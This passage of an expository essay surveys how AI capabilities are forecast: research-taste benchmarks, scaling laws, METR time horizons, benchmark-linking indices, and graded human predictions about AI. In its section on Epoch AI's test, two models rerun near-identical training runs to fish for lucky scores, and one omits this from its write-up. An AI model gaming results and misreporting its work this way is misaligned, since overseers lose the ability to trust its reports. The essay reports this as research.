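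A BrainBench question also includes the true result. Scientists write their abstracts after they know their results, so the background may hint at the findings. Someone deciding which experiment to run next has neither the result nor these hints.

### Agreement among safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Nobody carried out the proposals. The "right" answer to each question is the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred, so a model can score well by matching researchers' preferences without being able to predict which proposal would succeed.

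Those opinions differed a great deal. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. If the researchers were equally good judges and made their mistakes independently, each would have been right about 62% of the time, since 0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53. If they tended to make the same mistakes, they were right less than 62% of the time.

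Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they had different priorities, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. An experiment could resolve a disagreement about how well a technique works, but not one about how much weight to give novelty.

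The final test used 92 pairs in which a researcher was still confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. A score on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and if all 19 models tested had guessed, there would have been about an even chance of at least one reaching 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill.

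Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Strong performance on other tasks therefore doesn't seem to be enough to do well on this one. Either model might still choose good research, because its criteria may differ from those of the ten researchers.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from papers available in 2025, with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the later work but did much worse on the concrete approaches. Comparing a researcher's ideas with later AI-assisted work gives a similar result. Connes's survey of the Riemann hypothesis named several fields that the AI-assisted proof would use, but not the step that made the proof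 work.

### Testing ideas instead of choosing between them

A solver that can test ideas with little effort has less need to pick the right one in advance. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Each failure had a benchmark, so an agent could propose a method, measure how well it worked and try another. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks.

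The agents' best methods beat the researchers'. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. The agents' methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not practised on, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Eight hours leaves little time for testing, so this contest may have measured the number of attempts more than anyone's judgement. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' methods, which is better evidence about foresight. If the researchers had known roughly which methods would work, their ideas should have helped.

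Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier found, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents working this way did better than people on another problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tried to separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming them. On eight AI research problems, the model under test designed an experiment, a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the result, and the model then decided what to try next. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, so it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. The true figure could plausibly be between 1.15 and 4.4, and only 24 experts took part. Still, the result suggests that a model can be good at choosing the next experiment once it has some results, even if models in general are poor at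 predicting what researchers will think of a written proposal.

But plenty of feedback isn't always enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a new way to train language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a recent human-designed method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

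Sol's method, which it seems to have copied from older work, achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

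Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data but also fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by building on a partial copy of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to recreate it and gave up after several experiments went badly. A solver may therefore know which approach works and still fail to get it working.

Neither study can show whether people or AI systems are generally better at finding new methods. Epoch AI put the models at a disadvantage by comparing them with a human method that had already succeeded. Many human teams with the same budget would probably have found nothing as good. In Anthropic's comparison, the people were at a disadvantage because they had only a day. The problems also left different amounts of room for improvement. A small model that often deceives people can be improved a lot, and several different fixes may work, whereas Sol and Fable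 5 had to improve on a training method that was already strong.

### Domains that people understand less well

All these tests come from fields that people partly understand. The experts who judged pairs of AI ideas knew the benchmarks and could follow both methods. If they could barely do better than chance, people will probably do no better in a domain where they have no working model.

This inference is only suggestive, because the experts faced hard choices. Researchers usually compare a new idea with strong rivals, so both ideas in a pair tended to be reasonable. The same experts could probably have rejected a hopeless idea at once, which is useful when most candidates are hopeless. Experts also predict some things better than others. Economists, for example, predicted fairly well how hard people would work under different incentives. In a domain without a working model, people might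 not even be able to reject bad ideas without also rejecting good ones, as the 10th-century reader would have rejected the blueprint for the air conditioner along with the nonsense.

Poor foresight slows a solver down more when each test takes longer. Suppose one idea in 100 works and nobody can tell which. A solver that tries them in random order will need about 50 tests on average, or about 50 hours if each test takes an hour. The unpublished ideas in Wen and colleagues' study took researchers an average of 103 hours each to carry out. At that rate, the search would take about 5,200 hours, or more than two and a half working years.

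A forecaster may therefore learn more by asking how quickly and reliably a solver can test ideas than by asking experts which idea will work. Thompson's evolutionary algorithm could not predict which circuits would work, but it could test one in five seconds. A drug meant to prevent a disease of old age might need a trial lasting many years. Even a much stronger solver would have to pick good candidates before testing them, or build a simulation accurate enough to replace most of the trials.

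## Extrapolating AI capabilities from measured trends

A forecaster who can't tell which idea will work can still fit a curve to AI systems' past results and extend it, assuming that they will keep improving in the same way. This requires no model of how anyone solves the problems, and Genewein and colleagues trust it more than reasoning from theoretical limits. It predicts an outcome, such as a score or a date.

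### A formula for prediction error

Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text, which is a word or part of one. The model's error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to their losses:

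L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α describe the extra loss from a model that is too small, and B and β describe the extra loss from too little data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

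For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. Such a model typically assigns the right token a probability of e^−1.937, or about 14%. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes about 100 times the computing, lowers the loss to 1.814, and raises that probability to about 16%. A developer can therefore fit the formula to small models and estimate the loss of a large one before training it.

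Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down. The constants in these laws are also uncertain. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's formula to data recovered from the original charts and put E at 1.82. The losses predicted by the two versions differ by about 2% for the 70-billion-parameter model, but by almost 8% in the limit of unlimited size and data.

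To turn a scaling law into a dated forecast, forecasters must also predict how much computing developers will use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Multiplying these gives about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. If the true figure were 5, a five-year forecast based on 10 would overestimate the growth by a factor of 32.

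### Why steady improvement can look sudden

Knowing a model's loss isn't enough to tell whether it can do long division. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, every step has to be right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 95% per step it succeeds about 8% of the time, at 98% about 36%, and at 99% about 60%. An observer who records only finished tasks will see a success rate near zero for a long time and then a rapid rise.

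This calculation was central to a dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did little better than chance and models above a certain size did far better. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the small models' scores. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring often created the jump. A test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on arithmetic rose smoothly with size.

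Schaeffer's team was right that a forecaster can see some jumps coming by measuring accuracy on each step. But a person who needs the correct sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits right, so the models' usefulness did jump. Small errors in predicting per-step accuracy also become large errors in predicting overall success. A forecaster who expects 99% accuracy per step when the model reaches only 98% will predict about 60% success on a 50-step task, when the actual rate is about 36%. Forecasters also can't use this method for a proof that nobody has found, because they have no list of steps to measure.

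Later work tested how well researchers can predict scores on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

More flexible methods predict more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the records of many open models. The network predicts a model's later scores from its earlier ones and from its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, and it also worked on types of model and task that were absent from its training data. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps a formula but adds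 the length of the text the model reads, which improves predictions for arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation.

A prediction with an error of two points is accurate enough to help a developer decide whether to continue a training run. But the network predicts from a model's earlier scores on the task, which provide much less information when they are all zero.

### METR's time horizon

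Any one benchmark becomes uninformative once models get nearly everything right, so a long trend needs a scale that covers easy and hard tasks. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, have a model attempt the tasks, and fit a curve to its successes. One way to write the curve is

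chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the length of task it completes half the time. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 10% chance of completing a 72-hour one.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the AI usually works for much less time than the horizon. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. The experts METR timed were new to each project, so somebody who already knew the code would be faster.

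A horizon is also a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed at a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Someone who knew only that a task took people two hours could not have predicted which group it was in.

### How forecasts of the time horizon turned out

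The sharp break from the trend that some forecasters expected in 2025 did not come. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached less than a third of that. He estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical 210 days, but without any very large jump.

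In 2026, AI time horizons grew faster than the long-run trend implied. METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled every 196 days since 2019. In January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40. In February, METR estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

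METR published new measurements in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. A five-hour horizon grows to 18 hours in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and to 50 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. The forecasters who extended the trend were right that growth would stay exponential, but most of them used too slow a rate.

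The individual measurements are less certain than the trend. Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old test had few tasks hard enough for the model. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make each horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

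Equal multiples of task length do not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early doublings of the time horizon may have required less improvement than the later ones.

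### Joining benchmarks together

Epoch AI's method doesn't need human working times. Epoch AI compares models through the benchmarks they share, much as an examiner can compare pupils who sat different exams if enough pupils sat more than one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that

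score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with D = 2 and a = 2, GPT-4o, with an estimated capability of 1.77, should score 39%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 79%.

"A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" places the capabilities of 179 models and the difficulties of 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the values that best fit 1,324 scores. The calculation used no dates, but the capability of the best models rose in nearly a straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version of these capability estimates, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

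A single number summarizes a model's capabilities fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. But a single number hides differences between domains. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points more than Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software.

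The trend predicted GPT-6 Astra's overall score well. Ho and colleagues' trend of 0.55 a year equals roughly 13 to 16 points on the index. Extending it from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives 164 to 168 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was the leading model. An extrapolation made in September 2024 would have done slightly worse. It would have underestimated the following year's progress, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

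Changes in the pace of AI progress are hard to recognise while they are happening. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations where progress was steady.

The trend may have changed again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. GPT-6 Astra's score was close to the old trend, so a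 doubling of the pace may have been confined to Anthropic or not yet visible in the best released models.

### Two tests that went from very hard to nearly solved

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places players in small, game-like worlds without instructions, so they have to work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported at the benchmark's launch in March that people could solve every world and that the best AI models scored below 1%.

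By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Scores on that setup had therefore risen from under 1% to 79% in eight months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a different one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 100% isn't part of the same trend because it came from a different setup, but the gap of almost 30 points between Astra's two scores shows how much the software around a model can matter.

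FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had revised the problems in between, so the scores are not from exactly the same test, but the revision can't account for most of the 92-point rise.

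A steady increase in capability can take a benchmark score from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, such a score passes about 18% after three months, 59% after seven and 91% after eleven. Forecasting is difficult at the start, when every model scores close to zero and nobody can tell how far away the steep part of the curve is. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, but warned that they had probably overestimated the benchmarks' difficulty because so few models had scored well on them. FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the hardest, was saturated nine months later.

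### Test scores and everyday work

Models do much worse on work that is harder to mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks in METR's November update. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests for AI systems useful, and the models were worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

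In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted index scores into time horizons, meaning the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The conversion gave 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September, while the company data gave about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam argues that this gap is large enough to discredit forecasts based on time horizons.

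The 26.7 hours is Naam's calculation, not a measurement by METR, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. METR had said it expected horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a large gap doesn't contradict its results. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, which is a bigger problem for forecasters. If that continues, they can't correct for messy work by dividing every horizon by a fixed number, but four months is a short period.

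One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding success, is easiest to use on tasks where a computer can recognise success. Those tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark, so benchmark scores may rise faster than the abilities they are supposed to represent.

### Where the curve ends

Even an accurate trend doesn't predict which unsolved problem AI will solve next. FrontierMath Tier 4 was saturated in September 2026, and two months later Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, while P versus NP remained open. The scores gave no basis for predicting which of the two problems would be solved first, or that the proof would use chains of theta lifts. Unsolved problems can't be placed on METR's scale either, because it measures tasks by how long people take to finish them, and no person has finished these.

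A trend also can't be measured past the hardest tasks in the test. METR warned that its older tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Longer tasks take a lot of time to calibrate. Timing one expert on each of 100 month-long tasks would take more than eight years of expert work. Longer tasks may also measure something different from shorter ones. Cotra points out that a team can divide most month-long software projects into shorter pieces, whereas an hour of debugging usually has to stay with one person. An AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting them up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because planning the division is itself a long task.

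### Whether future AI will be a better version of present AI

Forecasters also have to decide which abilities to measure, and they usually choose ones that AI already has. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) objects that people who extrapolate tend to imagine future AI as a better version of present AI. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on a programmer's ability to write out the rules. Over the next decade, neural networks learned many tasks that nobody had written rules for. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which did not include programming, mathematics or image generation. A forecaster could have accurately extended the trend for every entry in that table and still missed most of what mattered by 2025.

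The same assumption can make an economic forecast much too low. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He started from estimates that language models could affect about 20% of work and that automation would be worth its cost for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. Erdil considers this reasonable for improved versions of 2024's language models, but not for systems that can do things those models couldn't.

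Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For other tasks he prefers to start from the human brain, which performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so learning to think like an adult takes about 10^24 operations. Developers were already using more than that to train a model, which suggests that they lacked a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most about 10^45 operations. Erdil estimates that developers have used up to 10^30 in total so far, and he treats each power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45 as equally likely to be enough. He expects their total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers 3 of the 15 powers of ten and gives a 20% chance of finding a good enough algorithm. He halves this because his assumptions may be wrong,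 then adds that the real chance should be well above 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely. A forecaster who thinks researchers search far more efficiently than evolution did would get a much higher figure.

Erdil's reasoning also implies an order in which AI will master tasks. Evolution had a very long time to improve sight and movement but almost none to improve scientific reasoning, so he expected AI to overtake people at science sooner than many economists thought. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit this prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. Progress in a science where checking is slow, such as drug development, would be better evidence for Erdil's view.

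## The record of human forecasts of what AI would solve

A forecaster can extend a measured trend and then adjust the result using whatever else they know about AI. Since 2021, participants in several contests and panels have given such judgements as probabilities, and enough of the deadlines have passed to compare their forecasts with what happened.

### Scoring probabilities

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says that rain is 80% likely scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% always scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. A person who thinks rain is 80% likely can expect an average of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16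 by saying 80%, but 0.20 by saying 100%.

A single surprise worsens a forecaster's score but reveals little about their calibration. A forecaster who gives 8% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.85 for that forecast, close to the worst possible score of 1. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 8% to each of twelve unrelated events has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them happen.

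In a 2021 debate, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, held that AI improves fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky thought a program that had learned to play Atari video games from unusually little practice contradicted this view. Christiano replied that isolated events he would have given about a 10% chance proved little. He said Yudkowsky would have to show that he gave such events higher probabilities without losing more accuracy on the other 90% of occasions, when progress was unremarkable.

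### Benchmark scores that rose faster than expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through the forecasting platform Hypermind. One was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

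Prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, so the forecasters had little to gain from careful work. The site also limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The June 2022 score on MATH was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

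The next year's forecasts were more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored his own forecasts from July 2022. The June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him much. Forecasters on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted MMLU scores that were much too low.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a larger tournament, held in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four concerned AI benchmarks or contests, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

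| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are related, because a better general-purpose language model raises all four results at once. Out-of-date information also explains part of the superforecasters' error. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed 55%. Steinhardt says this is because they did not foresee Minerva, the Google model that raised the record to 50% in the summer of 2022. The AI experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva.

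Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

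Experienced AI forecasters were still making the same kind of error in 2026. In January, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), where she reviews her forecasts five months early, she explains that a run of new theorems had convinced her this prediction was wrong, although the case proved more ambiguous when she checked.

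### The bet on the mathematical olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a concrete event on which their views differed, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Under the terms in Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, an AI would have to reach the gold-medal standard, within the contest's time limits, at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or more. Christiano started below 4%, then went up to 8% after looking at past problems and the scores that earned medals.

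Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought gold probably wouldn't happen. Christiano believed people understood the near future of AI well enough that a gold would surprise them. Yudkowsky thought it was harder to predict and was less willing to rule out a sudden success. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, so that a surprise could also count in Christiano's favor. Yudkowsky suggested several, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model, but they found none that would be settled in time.

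In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the threshold for gold that year. A prediction market on whether an AI would win gold resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement. His Brier score was 0.85 and Yudkowsky's was 0.71 (lower is better). Christiano had worked out beforehand that if an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted them equally might give Yudkowsky twice the weight, because Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% was twice his own 8%. If no AI won gold, the observer would give Christiano only 1.1 times the weight (0.92/0.84). He added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

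Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the year's hardest problem, and that didn't happen. Both companies' systems failed on problem 6 in 2025. A Google DeepMind system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but it took longer on some problems than the contest allows, and the hardest problem that year under Christiano's rule was problem 3, which the system missed. He was right that AI would take longest to solve the hardest problems, but this didn't help his forecast for gold, because a contestant can win gold without solving them.

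### Predictions that came too early

Other forecasters have expected too much. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov after 39 years, nearly four times as long as they had predicted.

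In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Programs can now find many abnormalities in scans, yet hospitals employ more radiologists than in 2016. Radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and decide which scans to order, and a program that reads one type of scan doesn't do those things. Hinton later said he had been talking about analysing images and had spoken too broadly.

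Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a public taxi service without human drivers in part of Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. Running a safe service is much harder than completing a demonstration drive. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death on the road, so a car has to handle situations a developer may not meet in years of testing.

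AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Hinton's prediction as a miss. Of its five settled forecasts, only the one that AI would win olympiad gold came true. The other three misses are predictions that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its one-in-five success rate isn't typical.

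The State of AI Report, an annual review, made 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and graded 33 of them as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Without a probability for each forecast, readers can't tell whether a 48% hit rate is good, because it would be poor for safe predictions and excellent for unlikely ones.

### Whether the kind of question matters

Contestants underestimated benchmark scores, while famous people overestimated how quickly AI would take over jobs and driving. The forecasters may explain this difference as much as the questions do. Simon, Hinton and Musk all worked on the technology they made predictions about, and the public remembers bold predictions better than cautious ones.

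Comparing different forecasts by the same people avoids this problem. The tournament's participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated progress in climate technology. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 320,000. The actual figure was about 10,000. So the participants can't have underestimated AI just because they expected all technology to move slowly.

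In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research. According to the blog Second Thoughts, the group later found that overall progress was at 65% of the predicted pace, mostly because benchmark scores and data-centre construction had kept up fairly well. But AI was speeding up people's work by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted.

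One likely explanation is that a single laboratory can set a benchmark record by succeeding once on problems with clear answers, while cheap hydrogen or automated radiology requires construction, official approval and changes in how thousands of organisations work.

Forecasters have not always underestimated benchmark scores or overestimated AI's effects in the world. One of Steinhardt's four benchmarks tested how well models recognise pictures altered to fool them, and scores reached 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%. Revenue is an effect in the world that forecasters have underestimated. In the AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews, one participant expected leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion. The survey's organisers put it at about $30.5 billion, though their starting figure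 may have been too low. Revenue was at 80% of *AI 2027*'s prediction when the group scored it, and has since passed the prediction. Revenue may have more in common with a benchmark score than with a hydrogen plant, because a customer can buy a subscription in a few minutes without rebuilding anything.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

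Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, at the time gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

The main new evidence was METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a speedup *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later.

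Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

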